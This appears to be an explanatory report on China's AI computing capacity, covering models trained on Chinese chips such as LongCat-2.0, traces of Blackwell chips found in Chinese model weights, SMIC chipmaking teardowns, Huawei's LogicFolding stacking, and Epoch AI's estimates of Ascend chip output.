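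Huawei and its partners have already done some post-training. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, the team used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to adjust all the parameters of V4's larger version. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), probably by the same team, describes post-training the V4 family on an Ascend system. Fitting such a large model onto Chinese chips and updating all of it is a serious test of their memory and network, but it can take very little compute. V3's post-training took 0.2 per cent of its total chip-hours.

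| Work | What it demands of the chips | Evidence on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-day compatibility | The model loads and answers correctly | Announcements by chipmakers |
| Inference at scale | Many small groups of chips, at an acceptable cost per answer | In use by October 2025; DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000 more chips |
| Post-training | One cluster, often for a short run | V4's larger version on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs |
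| Pre-training | Thousands of chips in step for weeks | LongCat-2.0 on about 50,000 chips; V5 planned for 2027 |

### Models trained wholly on Chinese chips

Huawei has trained its own models on its Ascend chips, including a Pangu model with 718 billion parameters that it described in 2025. It trained that model on about 6,000 chips at 30 per cent utilisation, which is the share of the chips' rated speed that went into the model's arithmetic. Huawei has an interest in making its own hardware look good, so a model that one of its customers trained on Ascend chips would be more persuasive.

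The most important example so far is LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said in June 2026 that it had trained and run the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. According to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, Meituan called it the world's first trillion-parameter model trained and run this way, but did not name the chipmaker. The chips were very probably Huawei Ascends, because a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, lists better fault handling in HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between chips, as part of the engineering work behind the model.

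According to the same list, Meituan's engineers had to cope with hardware faults, communication failures, memory shortages and numerical instability. They cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent, wrote their own versions of some operations to make results reproducible, and raised the precision of key components. Meituan reports that utilisation improved 1.5-fold but does not give the starting level.

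Meituan's other figures allow a rough comparison with DeepSeek's V3. Its cluster of 50,000 chips processed more than a trillion tokens a day, which works out to up to 1.2 million chip-hours per trillion tokens. DeepSeek needed 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens for V3. LongCat-2.0 uses about 30 per cent more parameters per token than V3, and after adjusting for that, Meituan used roughly five times as many chip-hours for the same amount of arithmetic. Each Chinese chip therefore did about a fifth as much useful work per hour as an H800, which Nvidia based on a 2022 design. The gap reflects both slower chips and lower utilisation, and V3's 8-bit arithmetic widens it if Meituan used 16-bit numbers.

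| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2024 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Parameters (used per token) | 671 billion (37 billion) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 1.6 trillion (about 48 billion) |
| Training text, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion | 30–35 trillion |
| Pre-training compute, estimated | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9–10 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
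| Chips | 2,048 H800s | Blackwell, on outside evidence | About 50,000 Chinese chips |
| Chip-hours per trillion tokens | 180,000 | Unknown | Up to 1.2 million |

At a trillion tokens a day, the whole run would have taken about a month. Meituan was able to train a model about as large as DeepSeek's best on slow chips because it had so many of them.

LongCat-2.0 also seems to perform well. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It did clearly worse than Google's and OpenAI's models on some tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. These are Meituan's own results, and nobody else could download the model to check them when Meituan announced it.

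LongCat-2.0's hardware also lacks independent confirmation. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded open-weight models in May 2026 and found that few developers state which hardware they trained on. Chips sold under Chinese brands can also contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. LongCat-2.0 is good evidence that developers can train large models without Nvidia chips, but not that China could have supplied the chips on its own.

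### Chips bought, rented and smuggled

Most leading Chinese models are still developed at least partly with foreign chips, which many developers bought before the export rules tightened. DeepSeek's parent company had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022. In the year when Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China, its disclosed sales there exceeded $9 billion, although that includes products with little use in AI.

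Other Chinese developers rent computing capacity and use it remotely. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Nikkei Asia, as cited by Singh. The 2026 figure is slightly above ChinaTalk's estimate of a fifth. The November rule on remote access may prevent the growth projected for 2027.

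Smuggling is harder to measure. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited six people who said that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder, suppliers shipped the chips legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, sent them through customs under false descriptions and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but would follow up any report, a response that Tom's Hardware headlined *Nvidia decries far fetched reports of smuggling*. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, cited US intelligence in a similar accusation against Moonshot in 2026, according to UA.News' *Дослідження виявило сліди Blackwell у китайських ШІ-моделях*.

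Until November 2026, all such claims rested on anonymous or secret sources. That month Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a group called Unemployment Labs, published evidence that anyone can examine. He found traces of Blackwell chips in the released weights of six models: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, explains how the method works. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A starting number, the seed, fixes their order, but the chip's processing units share the job, so where each number lands also depends on how many units there are. In a simplified case with 48 workers, one worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while with 40 it fills 1, 41 and 81. Training changes most of these values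 but leaves some unchanged, such as those for symbols that never occurred in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that would reproduce the unchanged values. Hopper chips have 132 units and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so a match identifies the chip generation.

In the test, a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, and an H100 reproduced the surviving values in V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the test gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

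But it identifies only the chip that filled in the starting values. DePue considers it possible but less likely that a developer did that on one machine and trained on others. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the report's warning that its findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke the rules. A specially configured AMD chip could leave the same traces in five of the six models, but the United States also restricts exports of that chip to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, renting Blackwell chips abroad did not appear to be illegal, though BIS disputes this. The four companies had not commented in the coverage The Vanguard reviewed.

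Independent checks are still limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he does not name them, and both companies compete with these developers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that by mid-November the published code covered only five sets of weights, which did not include V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and that no other group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Even so, the match for V4-Flash is hard to dismiss. Soha also reports that DePue found traces of Hopper chips in the latest models he examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun.

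DeepSeek may not have needed Blackwell chips for a run of V4-Pro's size. Scaling up V3's training time for the larger model and the extra text gives an estimate of about 7.9 million H800-hours, or three months on some 3,600 chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek had enough H800s for that, though it would have had fewer left for experiments. However, The Decoder reports that Blackwell chips contain circuits that speed up sparse attention, the family of shortcuts that V4 uses for long inputs. An efficient method can therefore make a developer want the newest foreign hardware more.

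### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is another way to benefit from other people's compute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that Chinese start-ups do this with their models, according to The Decoder's *Google OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseeks next big release*.

DeepSeek's technical reports describe distillation from its own models. The company distilled R1's reasoning into V3. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The reports don't rule out that DeepSeek also distilled competitors' models. Outsiders can't easily tell, because text generated by American models is now all over the web and can enter a training set by accident.

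Whether the practice breaks a company's terms of use hardly matters for the export controls, because some of the apparent efficiency of a model trained on the outputs of American models comes from American compute either way.

### How far behind

DeepSeek's lag behind the best American models has been roughly steady. CSIS rated its models from the winter of 2024–25 as broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which puts them about half a year behind. In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leaders by three to six months on reasoning. It did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, both from late 2025, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lag was probably longer on agentic tasks, since V4-Pro only approached Claude Opus 4.5 in DeepSeek's internal tests, and that model was already five months old. According to Singh, Moonshot's Kimi K3 further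 narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models in July.

DeepSeek chose the tests behind the three-to-six-month figure, and Heim and Huang warn that public scores understate the American lead because the leading companies don't release some of their best systems. If the figure is right, it corresponds to between 2.3 and 5 times less training compute on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, assuming both sides have equally good methods. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of what Forethought gives for today's leading runs. A tenfold shortage should produce a lag of about eight months, so something seems to have made up for a factor of two to four in compute.

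Better methods at DeepSeek could explain all of its apparent saving in compute. So could distillation, which Epoch AI guesses reduces the compute needed several-fold, or heavy post-training, which the estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP leaves out. A favourable choice of tests could also explain it, as could stronger American models that were not yet public. The size of the saving is uncertain too, because American developers rarely disclose their compute, and the models that DeepSeek compared itself with may have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

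Foreign chips also affect the comparison because they helped DeepSeek get the 10²⁵ FLOP it used to train V4-Pro, though they don't change how much the model achieved with that compute. If DeepSeek had been limited to chips that do a fifth of an H800's work, it would have needed about 18,000 of them to train V4-Pro in three months, and many more for the earlier experiments.

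## Chip teardowns and what factories can make without EUV machines

Huawei did not name the manufacturer of its newest phone processor when it launched the chip in autumn 2026, and SMIC did not answer a request for comment, according to The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*. Much of what outsiders know about advanced Chinese chipmaking therefore comes from teardowns, in which analysts buy a product, take out the chip and cut it open.

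### What a teardown can show

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) describe how their firm, SemiAnalysis, took apart the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's flagship phones of late 2025. The team photographed the bare die to see how much room each part takes up, then cut thin slices and measured the repeating structures inside with an electron microscope. The main measurement is pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next.

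Together, these dimensions help identify a manufacturing process. The Kirin's two thickest wiring layers had the same pitches as on SMIC's previous process, 1,920 and 4,600 nanometres, but its finest wires were 19 per cent closer together. These measurements are consistent with a new SMIC process based on the previous one.

Memory chips are easier to identify because their makers mark them. The 12-gigabyte phones had Samsung memory with a legible part number. Some of the 16-gigabyte phones also had Samsung memory, while others had memory that CXMT had packaged in November 2025. A laboratory that opened only one phone could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether Huawei uses Chinese memory.

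A teardown can't measure yield, because phones on sale contain only dies that passed their tests. It also doesn't show how many chips the factory made or who built its machines. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double from quadruple patterning, but not which wavelength of light had printed a layer. They report that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. Two companies could soon produce chips with the same identifying features, which may make it harder to tell who made a chip.

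### Findings since 2022

In 2022 SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC was shipping chips from its first 7 nm process, N+1. This contradicted the assumption that a factory needs EUV to reach 7 nm, which was already weak because TSMC's original 7 nm process didn't use EUV. TSMC first used EUV on that process's successor, N7+.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro followed in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, a chip that Huawei designed and SMIC made on N+2, its second 7 nm process. Huawei had seemed to be out of the market for high-end phone chips, because it had lost access to TSMC in late 2020 and had since used Qualcomm processors limited to 4G in its best phones. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, people doubted how much further SMIC could refine N+2, which was reputedly a close copy of TSMC's process.

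A teardown found TSMC logic dies and Korean HBM in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, which had looked like proof that China could make its own data-centre chips. Epoch AI says that in 2024 Huawei got around the controls by buying roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo.

Before analysts opened the Kirin 9030, observers had guessed that it was made on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of SMIC's N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified a new process, N+3, which was clearly denser than N+2 but much less dense than commercial 5 nm processes.

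The evidence on the Ascend 950 is thinner. Epoch AI relies partly on a purported photograph of one version, the 950PR, that shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. If the photograph is genuine, Huawei has mass-produced an AI chip without HBM by using slower memory and reserving the chip for work that needs less bandwidth.

### How multipatterning works

The finest pitch that a lens can print in one exposure is λ/(2 × NA), where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. For immersion DUV, λ is 193 nanometres and NA is 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nanometres. Factories need some margin, so they print at a pitch of around 80 nanometres. The Kirin 9030's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

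SMIC gets there with a method called self-aligned patterning. To make lines 32 nanometres apart, a factory can proceed as follows:

1. It prints and etches temporary ridges 128 nanometres apart, well within the scanner's ability.
2. It coats everything with a thin film, then etches straight down, which leaves film only on the two sides of each ridge.
3. It dissolves the ridges. Two thin walls remain for every ridge, 64 nanometres apart.
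4. It uses those walls as new ridges and repeats the coating, etching and dissolving. The walls are now 32 nanometres apart.
5. It etches the pattern into the layer below, then prints further masks to cut the long lines into separate pieces.

Stopping after step 3 gives double patterning, and going through step 4 gives quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC used ridges with this 128-nanometre pitch to make the Kirin's fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form its transistors. For comparison, they opened a cheap MediaTek phone chip made with TSMC's N6 process, which has a similar density and for which TSMC can use EUV.

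| Dimension | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of transistor fins | about 32 nm | 34 nm |
| Pitch of transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of finest wires | 32.5 nm, quadruple patterning | about 40 nm, double patterning |
| Height of a basic circuit cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

SMIC therefore needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC needs only double patterning. Each repetition adds coating and etching steps, and each cutting mask requires another pass through the scanner. If a layer needs four exposures with DUV but only one with EUV, the extra exposures reduce the number of wafers the DUV factory's machines can finish.

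Alignment also gets harder. Every cut has to hit one line and miss its neighbours, and the gaps between the Kirin's finest wires are only about 10 nanometres. If two passes are each off by a typical 3 nanometres, and the errors are independent, the typical error between them is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 nanometres. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, misplaced edges become a more acute problem as multipatterning gets more aggressive. The coating steps also leave small errors. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires alternated between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres in width, a sign of quadruple patterning.

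Losses also compound over many passes. If each pass leaves 99.5 per cent of dies unharmed, 40 extra passes leave 82 per cent unharmed (0.995⁴⁰).

### SMIC's nodes against TSMC's

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about half the density of TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which has about 224 million.

The Kirin 9030 also uses more power for the same work. Its best core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20 per cent faster at whole-number arithmetic. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs, which Ahmad and Wagner say are a few generations behind the newest ones.

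A single dimension can give a misleading impression of how advanced a chipmaking process is. The Kirin's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's current laptop chips, which are 36 nanometres apart, even though Intel's process, called 18A, is much more advanced. Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, so the wires on the front don't need to be as close together.

SMIC's next two nodes would be N+4 and N+5. The densities below are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what is feasible with DUV, not SMIC's published plans.

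| Process | Transistors per mm² | Comparable to | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+3, in production | 113 million | TSMC N6 | |
| N+4, estimated | 138 million | TSMC N5 | Shorter cells, with quadruple patterning on one or two more wiring layers |
| N+5, estimated | 164 million | The less dense version of Intel 18A | Power wiring and contacts on the back of the chip |

Ahmad and Wagner think each change for N+4 is plausible, but the changes together make it a harder step than N+3 was. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both moves over the next five years and Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, so Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to persist.

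### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

If defects fall at random across a wafer and any defect ruins a die, the yield is

*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of defects per unit area. Each of the 910C's two logic dies measures about 665 mm², or 6.65 cm². At an illustrative 0.2 defects per cm², its yield is exp(−1.33), or 26 per cent. The Ascend 950 also has two logic dies, but they measure about 400 mm² each, and at the same defect density 45 per cent of them would work.

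| Die | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.2 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030, about 140 mm² | 87% | 76% | 50% |
| Ascend 950, about 400 mm² | 67% | 45% | 14% |
| Ascend 910C, about 665 mm² | 51% | 26% | 4% |

More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and ignoring wasted silicon at the edge, a wafer gives 2.8 times as many working 400 mm² dies as 665 mm² ones. Each smaller die has only 60 per cent of the area, so the wafer gives 1.7 times as much usable silicon. At 0.1 defects, it gives 1.3 times as much. Epoch AI thinks this gain is the likely reason for the smaller dies, because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC and the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

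The formula understates how many dies a company can sell. CSIS explains that designers of advanced chips build in spare parts, and a manufacturer can electrically disable a faulty section and sell the rest as a slower model. Yield figures may or may not include such dies, depending on who calculates them.

Public estimates of SMIC's yield are scarce. Hindustan Times reports a figure of about 40 per cent from insiders, and Epoch AI uses 70 per cent for a Kirin phone chip, but only as an assumption in a worked example. The two figures may not conflict, because the defect density a yield implies depends on die size. A 40 per cent yield implies 0.65 defects per cm² on a die the size of the Kirin 9030 but 0.14 on one the size of the 910C's. Epoch AI's assumption implies about 0.26, at which 35 per cent of the Ascend 950's dies and 18 per cent of the 910C's would work. The range from 0.14 to 0.65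 is too wide to say whether SMIC's process is nearly as clean as a good commercial one or several times worse.

### Folding a chip in two

Huawei gets past the limit on density by stacking circuits. Its LogicFolding technique splits each block of circuits between two dies and bonds them face to face, so a signal that would have crossed the chip sideways travels a short vertical distance instead. The transistors are no smaller, but each square millimetre of the chip's footprint has two layers of them.

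Huawei presented the idea in May 2026. It unveiled the first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, alongside a folding phone on 7 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Tingbo He, who heads Huawei's chip business, reports in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) that density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, or 55 per cent. She says Huawei had taken the previous three years to achieve the same gain through ordinary shrinking.

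Those figures are not comparable with a foundry's. Huawei gives 155 million for the flat Kirin 9030 Pro, but Ahmad and Wagner measured that chip's process at 113 million using a standard mix of circuits. If the same ratio holds for the stacked chip, its 238 million becomes about 174 million, which is still below TSMC's N3P in a single layer.

Geekerwan, a Chinese review channel, soon had a laboratory slice open the new chip, and Kurnal, a semiconductor researcher, published photographs of both dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, the upper die holds the computing circuits, while the lower one holds mostly cache (fast memory for data the processor needs often) and input and output circuits. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares this to AMD processors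 that have extra cache on a separate bonded die. However, Huawei's connections are much denser, and nearly every major block spans both dies. Bùi also reports that the upper die was made with the N+3 process and the lower with N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. The teardown supports Huawei's claim to have split its blocks across two layers, but so far the split is mainly between computing and memory.

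Each die measures about 121 mm², according to ITHome's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. Connections 1.5 micrometres apart across that area would number about 54 million, which is consistent with Huawei's claim that the chip has 50 million, of which 10 to 15 per cent carry signals.

The measurements also show that the folded chip uses more silicon, about 241 mm² across its two dies compared with roughly 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. By Huawei's count, each layer averages 119 million transistors per square millimetre, fewer than the 155 million on the flat chip. LogicFolding therefore saves space in a phone but uses more wafers, which is a drawback for Huawei because its phone and Ascend chips share the same limited capacity.

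### Heat and yield in a stack

Engineers' usual objection to stacking dies is that heat from one has to escape through the other. Huawei says its new chip runs cooler than its predecessor. It reports that, at the same speed, power use fell by 66 per cent in the AI unit, 58 per cent in the graphics unit and 41 per cent in the fastest processor core.

A working circuit uses power *P* = α × *C* × *V*² × *f*, where α is how often its parts switch, *C* the capacitance that signals must charge, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Folding shortens the wires and so reduces *C*. But most of the saving in the AI unit came from lower voltage, as Tingbo He acknowledges. Huawei replaced one large and two small cores with four large ones, which let it cut the frequency by 63 per cent and the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. By the formula, those two cuts would reduce the power of an unchanged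 circuit to about 15 per cent of its original level. The actual figure was 34 per cent, because the new unit has much more circuitry. A flat chip with the same extra cores could have saved much of the same power, but it would have been larger.

The reassuring figures also apply only at matched speed. At full speed, the AI unit does 141 per cent more work than its predecessor and uses more power per square millimetre than the unit on the flat chip. A signal-processing block got hotter even at matched speed, because its power fell by a quarter while its area shrank by 40 per cent, raising power per square millimetre by 24 per cent. Huawei says it has fixed this in the 2027 version.

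An AI chip is a much harder case than a phone chip. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds, and data-centre operators want to run expensive chips intensively.

Yield may be the bigger obstacle. A factory can bond whole wafers, or it can test individual dies first and place only good ones on a wafer. Huawei bonds whole wafers because placing individual dies is accurate only to about a micrometre. But whole-wafer bonding pairs some good dies with bad ones. A stack works only if both dies do, so if a fraction *Y* of dies work, only *Y*² of stacks will. At 0.2 defects per cm², 62 per cent of stacks of two 121 mm² dies would work, but only 20 per cent of stacks of two 400 mm² dies, not counting bonding failures. Putting cache on the lower die probably helps, since memory tolerates defects better than logic.

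Nobody outside the supply chain seems to know the real figure. ITHome reports that one analyst suspects the finished chip has a low yield, because Huawei puts it only in the most expensive Mate 90 models. That is weak evidence, since phone makers often reserve their best chip for their most expensive phones.

### LogicFolding in AI chips

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several generations of phone chips before its first folded AI processor, the Ascend 990, in 2030. It aims to cut the bonding pitch from 1.5 micrometres to 1 in 2027 and 0.72 within three years, which would give more than 200 million connections. Citing a Chinese newspaper, TrendForce (2026) lists remaining problems that include warped wafers, alignment and design software, and expects work on them to take another three to five years.

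On the roadmap, density rises slowly to 292 million transistors per square millimetre by 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031, which Huawei equates with a 1.4 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner convert the 2031 target to 295 million on their scale and think it implies a third layer of logic, some use of EUV or a much denser DUV process. Counting layers the same way, they get 460 million for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip that stacks two TSMC dies. Nvidia is also expected to stack logic in 2028, on a 1.6 nm-class process. Stacking could keep Huawei's chips improving after ordinary shrinking stops, but it's unlikely to close the gap, because companies with denser dies can stack them too.

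Folding also requires its own equipment. Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover the machines that bond whole wafers, and it names EV Group as the key supplier. The controls do cover the machines that fill the vertical wiring with metal, a restriction that matters most for stacks of three or more layers. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026, but it isn't public whose machines joined the dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro.

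## Models of how much AI computing power China can produce

Analysts estimate China's chip output with supply models that start from factory capacity and follow the parts through to finished chips. They need these models because a teardown shows what a Chinese factory can make, but not how many chips it makes.

### From wafers to finished chips

A factory's output of working logic dies is the number of wafers it processes, times the dies on each wafer, times the yield. Each Ascend 950 uses two 400 mm² logic dies, and about 140 of these dies fit on a standard wafer. If 45 per cent of them work, each wafer supplies 63 good dies, enough for 31 chips. With 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could provide the logic dies for about 7.5 million chips a year. Even at a 14 per cent yield, it could provide enough for more than 2 million.

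The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sets a separate limit. The Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, while the 950DT, the training version of the 950, uses four. Two million stacks would be enough for 250,000 910Cs or 500,000 950DTs, regardless of how many logic dies were available. Modellers base their estimates on whichever part runs out first, then subtract the chips that fail in packaging.

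The last step is to convert chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950 is rated at 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51. The 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format used here, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, which gives about 0.79. The older chip therefore counts for more than its successor, but this is an artifact of the unit.

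Ratings also overstate how well these chips perform. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek's researchers concluded that a 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

In a 2026 study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. It calculates this total from four supplies of memory. The last column below is calculated from the speeds above.

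| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia is projected, by the same method, to sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. It would sell about four times as many chips as Huawei, and they would be more than six times as fast on average. Huawei's total computing power output would therefore be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or up to 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

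Epoch AI's stockpile calculation estimates how many more chips Huawei could make from the HBM it had left at the end of 2025. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made some 300,000 910Bs, an earlier chip that uses four stacks, and 610,000 910Cs, which use eight. Those finished chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but if a fifth of chips fail in packaging, Huawei used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in some of its 2025 chips, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

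### What anyone has observed

| Input to Epoch AI's model | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 0.51 or 0.79 H100-equivalents | Huawei's ratings |
| Origin of the 910C's parts | TSMC logic, Korean HBM | Teardown |
| Output of the 950PR | 750,000 | Press report of Huawei's plans |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 13 million stacks | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 80 per cent | Assumption |
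| Chips that survive packaging | 80 per cent | Assumption |
| Smuggled HBM | Enough for 230,000 chips over two years | Unusual revenue at two distributors, at an assumed $15 per gigabyte |
| CXMT's wafers for HBM, end of 2026 | 30,000 a month | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75 per cent | Assumption |
| Time from wafer to finished chip | Five months | Assumption |

Only the teardown is a direct observation. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative. It also assumes that CXMT reaches the rate of 30,000 wafers a month at the end of the year. Together with the five-month lag, that assumption cuts its estimate of output from Chinese HBM in 2026 by a factor of four.

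The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units this year. But half of Epoch AI's total comes from another report of Huawei's plans, so the two figures are not fully independent.

Huawei's expected revenue provides another check on production estimates. The company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At the start of the year, a 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan and a 910C about 90,000, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. At those prices, Epoch AI's numbers for these two chips would bring in about $12.5 billion, slightly more than the expected total, leaving no revenue for 320,000 950DTs. However, Huawei may not make that many 950DTs, and many of them may not reach customers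 until 2027.

There is particular reason to doubt the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. They would need about a million stacks, and in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If none of those chips were made, Huawei's total would fall only to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's.

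### Output from Chinese HBM alone

Huawei can use up a stockpile only once, and the United States can try to stop smuggling. Epoch AI therefore also estimates how much Huawei could make with HBM from CXMT and XMC alone, leaving out the 950PR as well. The gap with Nvidia is the product of two ratios:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, after manufacturing losses, as Huawei has from Chinese production, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute. Together, these give Nvidia about 197 times the computing power that Huawei can produce with Chinese HBM. In 2028, Nvidia's lead in HBM narrows to 11 times, but its lead in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so its total output is about 100 times Huawei's. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

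The first ratio falls because CXMT's wafers for HBM rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and because a higher proportion of the resulting stacks work. Epoch AI lowers Huawei's share of these stacks from 75 to 65 per cent because other Chinese chip designers also want memory. The second ratio rises because Nvidia will have moved mainly to Rubin Ultra, a much faster chip.

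Rubin Ultra's memory capacity is not publicly known. Early reports put it at 1 terabyte, later ones at as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes 256. If the chip had 1 terabyte and the same speed, it would have a quarter of the compute per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes, which would reduce the ninefold ratio to a little over two and the total gap to about 25-fold. Epoch AI says the gap stays above 20-fold even at the extremes of its intervals.

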